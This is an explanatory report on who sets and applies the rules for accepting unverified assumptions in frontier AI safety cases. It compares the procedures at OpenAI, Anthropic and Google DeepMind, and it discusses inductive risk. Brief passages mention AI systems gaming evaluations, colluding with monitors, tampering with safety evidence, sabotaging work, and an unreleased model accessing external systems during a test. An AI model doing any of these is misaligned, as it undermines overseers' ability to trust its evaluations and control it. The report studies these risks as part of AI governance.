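# Who sets the rules for accepting unverified assumptions in AI safety cases

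## What is an unverified assumption in a safety case?

A safety case is a structured argument, with supporting evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated context of use. The British nuclear industry formally adopted the practice in 1965 (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026), and it later spread to offshore oil and gas, railways, military aircraft and self-driving cars. Usually the company that builds a system writes the safety case, an internal or external reviewer examines it, and a board or regulator uses it to decide whether the system may go into service.

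Since 2024, researchers, governments and AI companies have tried to carry the practice over to frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models), but the work is unfinished. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, calls for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). It treats full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and says it is hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

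An unverified assumption is a statement that a safety case depends on but for which the developer lacks sufficient evidence. Some matter little, but others are load-bearing, which means that if one is false, the conclusion that the system is safe enough no longer follows. Every safety case has unverified assumptions, so someone has to decide which ones to accept. An acceptance rule sets out which unverified assumptions can be accepted, under what conditions and on whose authority.

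### Where assumptions enter

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024), an early statement of the idea for frontier AI, divides a safety case into four parts. The scope gives the conditions under which the argument holds, including the system's design, its safeguards, who can use it and for how long. The objectives define "safe enough", often through a risk threshold above which the system does not qualify. The arguments break the objectives down into smaller claims that together imply them. The evidence, such as test results and expert judgements, supports those claims.

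Buhl and colleagues illustrate the four parts with an invented model that anyone with a free online account can use. The risk is unacceptable if the model's probability of causing an event that kills 1,000 or more people is one in ten million per year or higher. This risk threshold already contains a value judgement. The argument, known as an inability argument, is that the model could not cause serious harm even if it tried, because it lacks certain dangerous capabilities. The evidence includes capability tests, a consultation of experts and a report from outside testers who tried to make the model misbehave.

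One assumption in the sketch concerns how much a model will improve after release. A model can become more capable even if its developer doesn't change it, because users find better prompts and programmers build better scaffolding, the software that gives a model tools and lets it work through a task in steps. Buhl and colleagues therefore include a buffer. The developer argues that the model would stay below the dangerous level even after a year of expected improvement from scaffolding and prompting, plus a certain amount of additional training. Once improvements have used up the buffer, the developer must write a new safety case.

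The size of that buffer is a forecast. The developer can support it by extrapolating past trends, as the sketch proposes, but nobody can verify it on the day of release. The promise of a new safety case also relies on someone noticing in time that the buffer is gone, which is a further assumption.

A safety case's arguments and evidence also rest on assumptions. An inability argument assumes that the list of dangerous capabilities is complete, and a capability test assumes that the testers got the model to perform at its best. Buhl and colleagues ask reviewers to judge whether a safety case depends on reasonable assumptions, but reviewers can judge only the assumptions they can see.

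Developers do not always write down the assumptions their safety cases depend on. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) grades safety frameworks, which are developers' standing policies for assessing and reducing severe risks from all their frontier models. One criterion is whether a framework clearly outlines the assumptions essential to its success. One framework scored 50% on it because the developer acknowledged that safety cases need many assumptions but did not spell them out. For arguments that depend on automated monitoring of a model, the graders suggest some assumptions a developer could state: that the model's written-out reasoning is faithful to how it reaches its answers, that the people who test the monitor are expert enough, and that the monitor and the model do not collude. Such an argument appears to depend on all three.

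### Defeaters and residual doubts

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, two specialists in the safety of critical software, proposed a method for finding and recording such weak points in *Assurance 2.0* (2020). They describe the method's current form in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2024). The safety case is a tree with the claim that the system is safe at the top. The subclaims under each claim should together logically entail it. Every branch must end in evidence, an assumption or a residual risk. An assumption is therefore an end point with no evidence under it.

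Reviewers then challenge the tree with defeaters, which are reasons to doubt a claim or a step in the safety case. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, give the example of a company that has successfully tested its emergency procedure. The defeater is that the company might not follow the procedure in a real emergency, in which case the test is weak evidence of what would happen. The developer can refute a defeater with further argument and evidence, or change the system so that the doubt no longer applies. If neither works, the defeater becomes a residual doubt, which remains after review and which someone knowingly accepts.

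Bloomfield and Rushby hold that no credible new information should be able to change the judgement in a finished case, and that the developer should eliminate all but negligible residual risks. Their method still requires someone to accept whatever remains, and *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes accepting the unresolved defeaters as a condition of completing the case. But Bloomfield and Rushby's two-page summary of the method does not specify who should accept them, and Barrett and colleagues found no procedure in it for assessing the risk from a residual doubt.

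The tree also allows a fairly exact definition of "load-bearing": an assumption is load-bearing if the top claim loses its support when the assumption fails. In the procedure that Barrett and colleagues follow, a claim and every claim above it count as unsupported until any defeater against that claim is resolved. Every assumption is load-bearing in a simple chain of necessary claims, but if two separate arguments support the same claim, an assumption used in only one of them may fail without leaving the top claim unsupported. A developer can therefore sometimes make an assumption less critical by adding a second argument that does not rely on it.

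When a conclusion depends on a chain of necessary claims, each claim also needs a high level of confidence. Barrett and colleagues examined a seven-component fragment of a safety case about cyberattacks and found that being 95% sure of its conclusion requires being about 99.3% sure of each component (0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95). This calculation assumes that the components are independent and all necessary, and other structures may be less demanding. A full safety case has many more than seven components, and Barrett and colleagues expect high confidence in the conclusion to be harder to reach as the case grows.

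Bloomfield and Rushby sort residual doubts by whether they lie in the logic of the argument, in the evidence, or in a step that is logically valid but unsound in the context of use. Barrett and colleagues tentatively add a category for AI that they call contextual doubt, which comes from conditions outside the developer's control. Doubt about whether the one-year buffer is adequate belongs in this category, because the answer depends on what thousands of outside programmers will build.

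### Untested and untestable assumptions

Developers leave assumptions unverified for different reasons, and an acceptance rule needs to treat them differently.

Some assumptions could be tested with existing methods, but the developer has not tested them. The cyberattack fragment contains the claim that the company can detect a new type of AI-enabled attack and take the model offline within seven days. A company can find out whether staff can shut the model down that fast by holding an unannounced drill. If it has never held one, the reason is a lack of time, money or attention.

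Developers cannot run a simulation to test whether staff would detect the attack, because nobody has seen an attack of this kind and so nobody knows what to simulate. Barrett and colleagues describe the circular problem that results. Developers cannot test a model for attacks that nobody understands yet, so they propose to watch for such attacks after release. But this monitoring might not work, and an assessment of that risk would also have to cover hazards that are unknown in advance. Barrett and colleagues suggest only putting more weight on resilience, the capacity to recover from harm.

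A similar problem affects tests of the model's behaviour. Buhl and colleagues warned in 2024 that AI systems may strategically change their behaviour to pass evaluations. If they do, more tests of the same kind do little to show whether the model will behave the same way in use. OpenAI's guidelines now provide for tracking whether a model recognises that it is being tested and adjusts its behaviour, as 卜 reported in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* ("OpenAI issues safety guidelines for AI training"). Evidence from inside the model might settle the question, but Buhl and colleagues judged the relevant science too immature to rely on.

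Extreme risks call for very low failure rates, such as one in a billion per hour, that lie outside individual human experience. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that testing a system purely from the outside provides "very low confidence". In conventional engineering, assurance comes largely from understanding how the system works, but developers of frontier models do not understand their systems in any detail.

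A developer can only partly verify that its buffer is large enough. It can measure how much its earlier models improved in the year after their release and check whether a buffer of the same size would have been enough. A reviewer could reasonably insist on this evidence, but it doesn't establish that the coming year will resemble the previous ones.

Other assumptions are simplifications that everyone knows are false. Engineers rely on them constantly, since a model of the world that left nothing out would be useless. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, call them "felicitous falsehoods", a term borrowed from the philosopher Catherine Elgin. They ask developers to search for these simplifications and show that each is true enough for the decision at hand. A simplification that is harmless when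 a company is choosing an office chatbot could be unacceptable when the company is deciding whether to let an AI agent write the control code for factory robots.

If the developer could have tested an assumption, a rule-maker would naturally require the test or let the assumption stand for a short period until the results arrive. When no current method can test the assumption, the rule-maker can only limit the exposure (by narrowing the scope, shortening the period of validity or adding a safeguard that does not depend on the assumption), accept the doubt openly, or reject the assumption. Developers have some incentive to describe an expensive test as impossible, so it matters who decides whether an assumption can be tested.

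### How much one assumption can weigh

A worked example shows how much a single critical assumption can change the result. It uses the threshold from Buhl and colleagues' sketch, one in ten million per year. The other numbers are illustrative and don't describe a real model.

Suppose the assumption is that the one-year buffer is large enough. If it holds, the yearly risk of an event that kills 1,000 or more people is 5 in 100 million, half the threshold. If it fails, the model acquires dangerous capabilities that the safeguards were never meant to handle, and the yearly risk is 1 in 1,000. Write *q* for the probability that the assumption fails. The total risk is then the average of the two cases, weighted by their probabilities:

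total risk = (1 − *q*) × 0.00000005 + *q* × 0.001

| Chance that the assumption fails | Total yearly risk | Compared with the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 in 100 million | half |
| 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 10 million | equal |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in 1 million | about 10 times over |
| 1 in 100 | about 1 in 100,000 | about 100 times over |

Being 99% sure of the buffer is not enough to accept it, because the remaining 1% puts the total risk at about 100 times the threshold. The chance of failure must be below about 1 in 20,000 to keep the total risk under the threshold. Even the 99.3% confidence that Barrett and colleagues considered very challenging to reach leaves a 0.7% chance of failure, about 140 times that limit.

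Better evidence about the risk when the assumption holds would barely help. Even if the developer showed that this risk was zero, the permitted chance of the assumption failing would only rise from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 10,000. Reducing the risk when the assumption fails would help far more. If an additional safeguard cut that risk from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000, the developer could tolerate about a 1 in 200 chance of the assumption failing.

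Nobody can tell a chance of 1 in 20,000 from a chance of 1 in 2,000 for next year's software, which limits what such a calculation can do. Barrett and colleagues found it hard to put credible numbers on confidence, but they also found that trying to do so led to better safety cases. The calculation is most useful for showing which assumptions a reviewer can accept quickly and which need a deliberate decision.

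### Three decisions and four degrees of participation

"Who decides?" covers three separate decisions, and the buffer can illustrate each of them.

Writing the acceptance rule means deciding in advance which kinds of unverified assumption a safety case may rely on. A rule for buffers might let a developer rely on a forecast for at most six months, provided it remeasures the model's capabilities every month. Applying the rule means judging whether the buffer in a particular safety case satisfies it. Checking means finding out later whether the developer made the monthly measurements and withdrew the safety case when the buffer ran out.

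The literature tends not to distinguish setting a standard from making decisions under it, and some apparent disagreements disappear once the two are separated. Feakins and colleagues write that regulators, users, developers and other affected parties need to decide how much residual risk they will tolerate. They also write that the "risk owner", the person or body with the duty to keep the system safe, decides whether to accept a given risk or spend more on reducing it. These statements are compatible if the wider group sets the tolerable level and the risk owner works within it. Buhl and colleagues likewise note that when a safety case serves a regulator, the regulator typically sets the objectives and the developer chooses the arguments.

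The three decisions also require different knowledge. Applying a rule to one assumption can require confidential test results and considerable technical skill. Checking often requires little more than access to records. Writing the rule requires some technical understanding and a view on what risks people should have to bear, which Bloomfield and Rushby call "a social and political issue". A group may therefore be better suited to one of these decisions than to another.

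Participation also comes in degrees. People who are informed learn what the developer has assumed and what was decided, possibly after the fact. People who are consulted can comment before the decision and are assured that the decision-maker will consider their comments, but the decision-maker can still reject them. People with a vote have a fixed weight in the outcome but can still be outvoted. A person with a veto can block acceptance alone. 卜 reports that OpenAI's guidelines give each senior leader who reviews a safety case a veto over the training run.

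The same degree of participation can have quite different effects depending on the decision. For example, a veto over one assumption in one safety case can only make the outcome more cautious, while a veto over the writing of the rule can block a stricter rule as easily as a laxer one. A proposal to "give civil society a say" or to "involve external evaluators" is incomplete unless it specifies the decision and the degree of participation.

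### The missing standards

In the industries that developed safety cases, the people who write and review them start from existing rules. Carmakers have ISO 26262, an international standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems, and British offshore operators have had regulations requiring safety cases since 1992. Feakins and colleagues argue that work on AI safety cases has borrowed the name and the basic idea without such rules. Frontier AI has no established regulations or industry standards from which a developer could derive specific safety requirements. Feakins and colleagues also criticise a habit of arguing for safety only at release, whereas other industries build the argument from the first design decisions until the system is retired.

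The criticism about timing is weaker than when it was published in March 2026, because OpenAI's September guidelines apply to training runs. The criticism about standards is harder to answer. Buhl and colleagues had themselves listed the lack of an agreed "bar" for an adequate safety case as an open problem, along with the lack of review bodies with enough expertise. They argued that developers should write safety cases anyway, because a bar would emerge through practice, but warned decision-makers not to rely on the results too early. Feakins and colleagues do not want standards that fix the arguments in advance, because they value the flexibility of safety cases.

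A standard like ISO 26262 specifies how much assurance work a given level of risk requires, so an engineer who wants to leave an assumption unverified has to justify that choice against an external standard. Developers of frontier AI, however, have to decide for themselves how much assurance is enough, as Barrett and colleagues observed in 2025.

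## Who decides now which assumptions may stand?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each decide for themselves which assumptions may stand. Employees write the safety documentation, colleagues review it, and executives or an internal council judge whether it is good enough. The companies differ in how many people can reject a weak assumption and in how much outsiders learn about it afterwards.

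### OpenAI

OpenAI's guidelines of September 28, 2026, according to 卜, require the safety case for a training run to cover three layers of protection: training methods that discourage misbehaviour, sandboxes (closed computing environments) that contain the model, and monitoring that catches known kinds of misbehaviour during the run. Once the case is finished, a colleague who did not write it looks for holes in the argument, estimates the risk independently and puts both in a "dissent report". The training team has to respond.

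The safety case then goes to senior leaders, among them the head or vice president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Each has a veto, so an assumption stands only if all of them accept it. OpenAI also holds the leaders in charge of a run accountable for its safety case and for the response to any incident, and counts both in their performance reviews.

Internal oversight bodies, such as the Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board, can read the safety case, and auditors get enough access to verify its contents. 卜 mentions a veto only for the senior leaders. 卜 does not specify whether the auditors are employees or outsiders, which matters because no one outside the company would help check the safety case if the auditors were employees.

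OpenAI has a procedure for assumptions that fail later. If someone discovers a problem that may invalidate the safety case, such as a new security hole, the company has to start a plan for pausing all affected runs. A run also pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority safety alert in time. After a serious incident in which a model acted against its developer's intentions, OpenAI is to publish the findings and the changes it made, and to notify affected third parties as soon as possible. The public therefore might not learn about a false assumption that did no harm.

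OpenAI calls these guidelines initial and expects them to evolve. Its rules for releasing models are separate and were also changing. In May, OpenAI (2026) described its Preparedness Framework as the foundation for managing the most serious risks. A Safety Advisory Group evaluates models and reports to OpenAI's leadership and the board's committee, according to the 2025 edition of *All the lab's AI safety plans*. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that by August OpenAI was rewriting its safety rules, after an unreleased model had accessed external systems during an internal cyber test.

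### Anthropic

Anthropic puts most of its safety argument into risk reports. Under version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on July 8, the company publishes a report every three to six months. Each report covers all publicly available models and some that only employees use. It describes the threats, the evidence about each model, the safeguards, the remaining risk and Anthropic's reasons for thinking the benefits justify that risk. Many of the models are already in use when the report appears, though Anthropic also publishes a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model.

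Anthropic's own experts assess the risks and write the report. Colleagues check it for weak methods and missing evidence, and the company usually asks outside experts it trusts for comments. Everything then goes to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of implementing the policy. These two make the "ultimate determination" of whether the risk assessment is adequate. Afterwards they share their decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and appoint some of its directors.

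The board and the Trust must both approve the report if a "marginal risk" argument plays a major role in the decision to go ahead. This is the argument that Anthropic's models add relatively little danger because other companies' models pose unavoidable risks.

External review is compulsory only when a report covers a "highly capable" model and the report's public version omits information that a reasonable outside safety researcher would consider important for judging the overall risk. "Highly capable" means either that Anthropic's models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or that AI progress has roughly doubled in speed, probably because AI now automates much of the research. Anthropic decides whether a model is highly capable, and the chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board or the Trust can declare that the omissions are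 serious enough to require review.

In April 2026, version 3.2 gave the Trust the power to request an external review of a risk report even when these conditions aren't met, according to Anthropic's (2026) log of changes. Anthropic still selects the reviewers, after consulting the board, but the Trust must approve them. These reviews can be public or private. Version 3.2 also formalised a requirement to brief the Trust regularly.

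Reviewers must know how tests for dangerous capabilities can mislead, and they must have reasons to be candid. Anthropic shows them the whole report except what it must withhold for legal reasons, although it may divide the sections among several reviewers. It asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. They are free to criticise both the report and the company's conduct, as long as they leave out confidential details.

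External reviewers receive the report at about the same time as the board and the Trust, normally after the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have approved it. A reviewer who finds an assumption unreasonable can therefore embarrass Anthropic but can't stop the approval. The company says it will try to complete external reviews before the board and the Trust consider the report, and that it may require this later.

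The policy is the closest thing Anthropic has to a set of rules for these decisions. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to it, and the board approves them in consultation with the Trust. About once a year, a third party checks whether Anthropic followed the main procedures, but not whether its conclusions were right.

### Google DeepMind

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) applies to the models Google DeepMind builds. Version 3.1 came out on April 17 and was still the newest edition in late September (Rijo, 2026, *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI*). Google tests each new frontier model against "critical capability levels", at which a model without safeguards could contribute to severe harm. Version 3.1 added lower "tracked" levels for harm that is significant but not severe.

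A model that reaches none of these levels counts as acceptable. If a model reaches one, Google adds safeguards and assesses the remaining risk. For a critical level, it also prepares a safety case. Google DeepMind (2025) had already introduced "explicit determinations of risk acceptability" the previous September. For a model that people could misuse, Google considers how well the safeguards work, how widely it will release the model, what other public models can do, and how often related harm has occurred. The framework recommends security levels to prevent model theft, but Google may accept a different level that it judges adequate, for example because it matches the protection of similar models.

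An internal governance body must approve the safety case before Google can deploy a model broadly, according to *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*, a summary by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in companies' terms. An earlier edition of the framework, quoted in *All the lab's AI safety plans*, named three company councils that could approve the response when a model came close to a critical level.

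Google also sets "alert thresholds" below the critical levels. These are meant to warn the company if a model might reach a critical level before the next full assessment, so they serve the same purpose as the buffer in Buhl and colleagues' sketch. When a model triggers an alert, Google analyses the risk and plans a response. If it finds the risk acceptable and the critical level still distant, the response may include moving the alert threshold. This can be reasonable, because an alert that comes too early is not much use. But Google itself sets the threshold, judges whether the alert came too early and decides whether to move the threshold.

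Google involves external experts "as needed" and may engage governments and other outsiders "where appropriate". It acknowledges that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis", because the science is still developing.

Google has begun to write down its assumptions. Its safety and security report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (October 2026), includes about three pages headed "Key assumptions" in its assessment of loss of control, the risk that people can no longer control an AI system. The report also has sections on independent external testing for weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Publishing the list lets outsiders dispute specific assumptions, but it doesn't give them a part in the decision.

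### What outsiders can influence

The table applies the degrees of participation from the previous section to each decision. It counts the Long-Term Benefit Trust as an outsider, which is debatable.

| Developer | Writing the rule | Applying it | Checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Anyone may comment on the published guidelines | No defined role for outsiders; senior leaders inside the company each have a veto | Auditors get access; the public is informed after serious incidents |
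| Anthropic | The Trust is consulted; the public is informed | Trusted experts are usually consulted; the Trust has a veto when a marginal risk argument plays a major role | External reviewers comment if both conditions hold or the Trust asks; a third party checks procedures about once a year |
| Google DeepMind | The public is informed | External experts are consulted when Google sees a need | The public is informed through safety reports |

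The trustees are not Anthropic employees and have no financial stake in the company. But the Trust is part of Anthropic's governance, and much of its information comes from the company's briefings. If the Trust counts as an insider, these procedures give no outsider a vote or a veto over any of the decisions.

Outside oversight has nonetheless developed since the first safety frameworks. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, the research organisation METR reports that the developers of the three early frameworks it compared had said only that they intended to explore oversight by third parties or boards. Anthropic now has rules for when an external review is required and who can do it.

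### No written acceptance rule

None of the three developers has a written rule for accepting unverified assumptions. Their procedures specify who approves a safety case or risk report, but not which kinds of assumption are acceptable, what evidence each kind needs or how long the developer may keep relying on it.

A training team at OpenAI might assume that a model will not become dangerous before the next round of tests. The colleague who writes the dissent report could object that nobody has verified this, and the team could reply that past trends support it. The chief scientist could still veto the run. But they have no common standard for how much evidence is enough, so another chief scientist could follow the same procedure and approve the same run on the same evidence.

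An early version of Anthropic's policy had something closer to a rule, a sixfold buffer to allow for a model's further growth. In October 2024 Anthropic reported that its tests in one area had not been designed to establish that buffer. It couldn't make confident predictions with its techniques, so it had relied on "empirical observations and rough predictions", and it judged the risk to be minimal. The next version of the policy dropped the number because the science of testing was too immature to determine how large a buffer should be.

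Dropping a number that nobody could verify was reasonable, but it left the policy with no fixed limit on how far Anthropic could rely on its own forecasts. The company had written the rule, found that it hadn't fully complied, judged the lapse harmless and then rewritten the rule.

The marginal risk procedure in Anthropic's policy is the nearest thing the company now has to an acceptance rule, because it specifies a kind of argument, when it may be used and who must approve it. If Anthropic considers industry-wide risk high and justifies going ahead by comparing itself with other developers, it must explain what it knows about their models and safeguards, how the comparison affected its assessment, what benefits it expects, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. When the comparison plays a major role, the board and the Trust decide. The premises often need this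 scrutiny, because Anthropic concedes in the same policy that it will often know too little about other developers.

A developer could in principle write similar procedures for forecasts or untested safeguards. Google, by contrast, treats comparison with other companies' models as an ordinary factor in deciding whether to accept a risk.

Anthropic has also proposed a strict standard for assuming that AI systems have not tampered with evidence about their own safety. It recommends that, once these systems do much of the research behind a risk assessment, developers carefully analyse whether the systems could have manipulated key evidence. This is one of its recommendations for the whole industry, which the company says it cannot commit to following unilaterally.

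### The case for developer control

A developer knows things about its model that outsiders learn late or never, such as how it trained the model, which tests gave confusing results and how often its monitoring misses something. Google, for example, may use information about how much AI has sped up its research to judge whether a model is near the critical level for automated AI research. An outsider could read a summary of that information but would struggle to check its accuracy.

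Also, few outsiders are ready to do the work. Anthropic calls external review an experiment because "there are no well-established organizations or procedures" for it. The shortage was no surprise, since Buhl and colleagues had urged governments in 2024 to help develop a third-party ecosystem. Inexperienced reviewers with a veto could reject sound assumptions and miss unsound ones.

Developers can also act quickly. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks while it strengthened its research environments and extended its monitoring, according to a company statement in Constellation Research's *OpenAI*. Its largest planned run stayed on hold for longer. External review takes more time. If Anthropic publishes a risk report on the day it goes to the board, the report may describe the company as it was 30 days earlier. Reviewers may receive it a week later and then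 have 30 days to comment, by which time the information could be 67 days old.

Some of the evidence is dangerous to share, because a detailed description of a model's safeguards could help an attacker get past them, and details of its training could help a competitor. Anthropic used to share the unredacted risk report with all staff who have regular clearance. Since July it has promised that version to at least 200 employees, because some information that is important to the assessment is too sensitive to share more widely.

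Finally, developer control makes it clear who is responsible for each system, or who its risk owner is, in Feakins and colleagues' term. Anthropic's policy names the two officers who approve a risk report, and OpenAI ties its leaders' performance reviews to the safety case. If a panel of companies, officials and campaigners approved an assumption together, each member could blame the others when it failed.

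The argument from speed does not rule out giving outsiders a veto over accepting assumptions, because a developer could still stop as quickly as it needed to, without anyone's permission. The veto would delay only decisions to go ahead. Such a delay can be harmful, and it could even reduce safety if the developer was waiting to release a safer model, but the veto would not have prevented OpenAI's pause.

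The need for secrecy justifies choosing external reviewers carefully and binding them to confidentiality, but not excluding them. Anthropic is prepared to give external reviewers a fuller report than it promises to its regular staff.

The arguments from knowledge and responsibility are stronger, but they mostly concern applying a rule. Writing a rule requires much less inside knowledge of any particular model, and the risk owner can still be responsible for decisions made under a rule others wrote.

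### Conflict of interest and confirmation bias

A developer that accepts an assumption can then train or sell its model. If the assumption is false, much of the harm may fall on people outside the company. The developer therefore has a reason to accept more assumptions than those people would want, even if all its employees are honest.

Anthropic has acknowledged a form of this problem. Under its old policy, declaring that a model had crossed a capability threshold could oblige the company to adopt very costly safeguards or pause development, which gave it an incentive not to make the declaration. Anthropic cited that incentive as one reason for rewriting the policy in February 2026, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI.

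A decision from the same month shows how much room for judgement there was. Anthropic determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for automating AI research, but said that ruling this out confidently was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". To its credit, the company also published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage its work. Crossing the threshold would have required Anthropic to argue more fully that it had dealt with the risks of misaligned goals. Two weeks later the new policy removed that requirement, though Williams and Freund expect the risk reports to include some of the same analysis.

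The new policy makes it less burdensome to declare that a model has crossed a threshold, but some burden remains. The threshold for automated research now also helps determine when external review is compulsory, and Anthropic revised its definition in April and again in July. The company says the threshold has been difficult to define, which is plausible, and the Trust can request a review regardless of the threshold. Still, a developer that helps define when its own review is compulsory has a conflict of interest, even if it doesn't act on it.

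Confirmation bias is a problem even without a financial incentive. People who have spent months building an argument tend to notice the evidence that supports it and explain away the rest. OpenAI's dissent report is a sensible remedy, because it makes someone responsible for finding faults. Anthropic similarly asks for internal feedback on weak methods and gaps in the analysis.

But the colleagues who do this work have the same employer as the people they criticise, and often the same beliefs about how AI development should go. Anthropic's rules for the external reviewers who comment on its risk reports address this kind of problem. Reviewers may not have a financial interest in the company or a close personal relationship with anyone who works there, and they should not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies for their success. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer,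 who approve the reports, could not meet these conditions, so Anthropic requires less independence from them than from the reviewers.

Developers can also reorganise the teams that assess their models. Goryachev (2026), in *OpenAI's IPO Push Dissolved Its Catastrophic-Risk Safety Team*, relays a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team, which tested whether models could help with biological or cyber attacks, and moved its work into other groups ahead of a planned stock market listing. In August, Darth Sahara (2026) reported in *Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind* ("Google moves its AI risk assessment team out of DeepMind") that Google had decided to move 90 specialists who assess Gemini's risks from DeepMind to its public policy and government relations unit.

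Neither change shows that the assessments got worse. Google's change might help by separating the assessors from the people who build the models. But a unit that deals with governments has its own reasons to prefer reassuring results, and a safeguard against bias is weaker if the company it restrains can reorganize it.

Williams and Freund concluded that Anthropic would "effectively be grading its own homework", because it sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact, but they welcomed the risk reports as a real gain in transparency. Their criticism predates version 3.2, and the Trust's new powers address part of it. Anthropic no longer has sole control over whether a review takes place and who carries it out, though it still decides whether to act on the findings.

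Anthropic's policy states that the best system would probably have third parties govern all the relevant frontier developers and determine whose safety arguments are adequate. It suggests that, until such a system exists, auditors and standards organisations might review the arguments under voluntary schemes.

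## Is accepting an assumption a technical judgement or a value judgement?

If accepting an assumption is a purely technical matter, the people who know most about the model should decide, and most of them work for its developer. But if the decision also depends on how much weight to give to safety, speed and money, technical knowledge alone doesn't entitle anyone to make it. Philosophers of science have long debated the general question of whether scientists can accept a hypothesis without making a value judgement.

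### The argument from inductive risk

Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, starts from the premise that evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis. A scientist who accepts a hypothesis must therefore decide that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it must be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner compares a drug that may contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient with a batch of belt buckles that may be defective. An inspector with equally good evidence about both could reasonably accept the buckles and reject the drug.

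Ordinary statistics involves the same judgement. A researcher who tests at the 5% significance level has a one in twenty chance of finding an effect when none exists, and the choice of 5% rather than 1% doesn't follow from any theory. Rudner also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project's scientists had wanted to be that the first atomic explosion would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had consciously considered the question.

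The philosopher Carl Hempel later called this problem inductive risk, the risk of harm from wrongly accepting or wrongly rejecting a hypothesis. *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (Douglas, 2000) recounts that Hempel distinguished four outcomes: accepting a true hypothesis, rejecting a false one, accepting a false one and rejecting a true one. He argued that nobody can formulate an adequate rule of acceptance without first deciding how good or bad each outcome is. In a safety case, relying on a false assumption may injure people, while rejecting a true one may needlessly hold back a useful model.

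### A decision rule

Hempel's outcomes lead to a simple rule. Write *p* for the chance that the assumption is false, *H* for the harm that follows if the developer relies on it and it is false, and *C* for the cost of refusing it if it is true. The developer should rely on the assumption only if

*p* × *H* < (1 − *p*) × *C*

The left side is the expected harm of relying on the assumption, and the right side is the expected loss from refusing it. This comparison is a special case of a standard rule for choosing between two actions, which Jeffrey (1956) gives in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*. For each possible state of the world, the decision-maker multiplies the difference in value between the two actions by the probability of that state, then adds up the results. *H* therefore measures how much worse things turn out than if the developer had refused the assumption and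 accepted the delay.

Suppose the assumption has a 0.5% chance of being false and refusing it would cause a delay that costs $1 billion. The expected cost of refusing is $995 million. Relying on the assumption is right if the harm is valued at $100 billion, which makes the expected harm $500 million, but wrong if the harm is valued at $1 trillion, which makes it $5 billion. The expected harm equals the expected cost of refusing when the harm is valued at $199 billion.

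Two people with the same evidence could agree that a failure would kill 10,000 people and still disagree about how bad that would be, and no test of the model could settle their disagreement. One might value each life at $10 million and put the harm at $100 billion. The other might consider a single disaster of that size ten times worse than the same number of separate deaths, and put the harm at $1 trillion.

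Evidence still matters a great deal, as the next table shows for three different chances of falsehood.

| Chance that the assumption is false | Expected cost of refusing | Expected harm, if valued at $100 billion | Expected harm, if valued at $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | about $1 billion | $50 million: rely | $500 million: rely |
| 0.5% | $995 million | $500 million: rely | $5 billion: refuse |
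| 5% | $950 million | $5 billion: refuse | $50 billion: refuse |

The two people disagree only when the chance is 0.5%. More generally, the rule allows an assumption to be accepted if its chance of being false is below *C* / (*C* + *H*), which is about 1% for a harm of $100 billion and about 0.1% for a harm of $1 trillion. The decision depends on how they value the harm only when the chance is between those two limits.

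The result also depends on whose losses count. A developer might value the whole harm at $1 trillion but count only the $50 billion it expects to pay itself. Its expected loss would then be $250 million, and it would rely on an assumption that it should reject if it counted everyone's losses.

A fixed risk threshold, such as the earlier example's 1 in 10 million per year, doesn't account for what is lost by refusing. Whoever sets the threshold must either weigh that loss beforehand or ignore it.

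### Values inside the research

Rudner and Hempel focused on when a scientist accepts or rejects a hypothesis. Douglas argues that inductive risk is present much earlier, when scientists choose a method, classify their data and interpret the results. Her example is research on whether dioxins, a group of industrial pollutants, cause cancer.

In a study published in 1978, toxicologists at Dow Chemical gave rats dioxin for two years and then examined their livers for tumours. Other pathologists re-examined the slides in 1980, for the US Environmental Protection Agency, and again in 1990, at the request of the paper industry. The three groups reported different numbers of tumours from the same slides. In 1990 the seven pathologists could not agree on how to classify some abnormalities, so they decided by majority vote.

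A pathologist who treats every borderline case as harmless will miss some cancers, and regulation may then be too weak. One who treats them all as cancer will miss fewer but raise more false alarms, and industry may then pay for unnecessary regulation. Hiding which rats had received dioxin would normally reduce this problem, but most of the borderline cases came from rats on the two higher doses, which the pathologists could recognise because their livers showed visible signs of poisoning.

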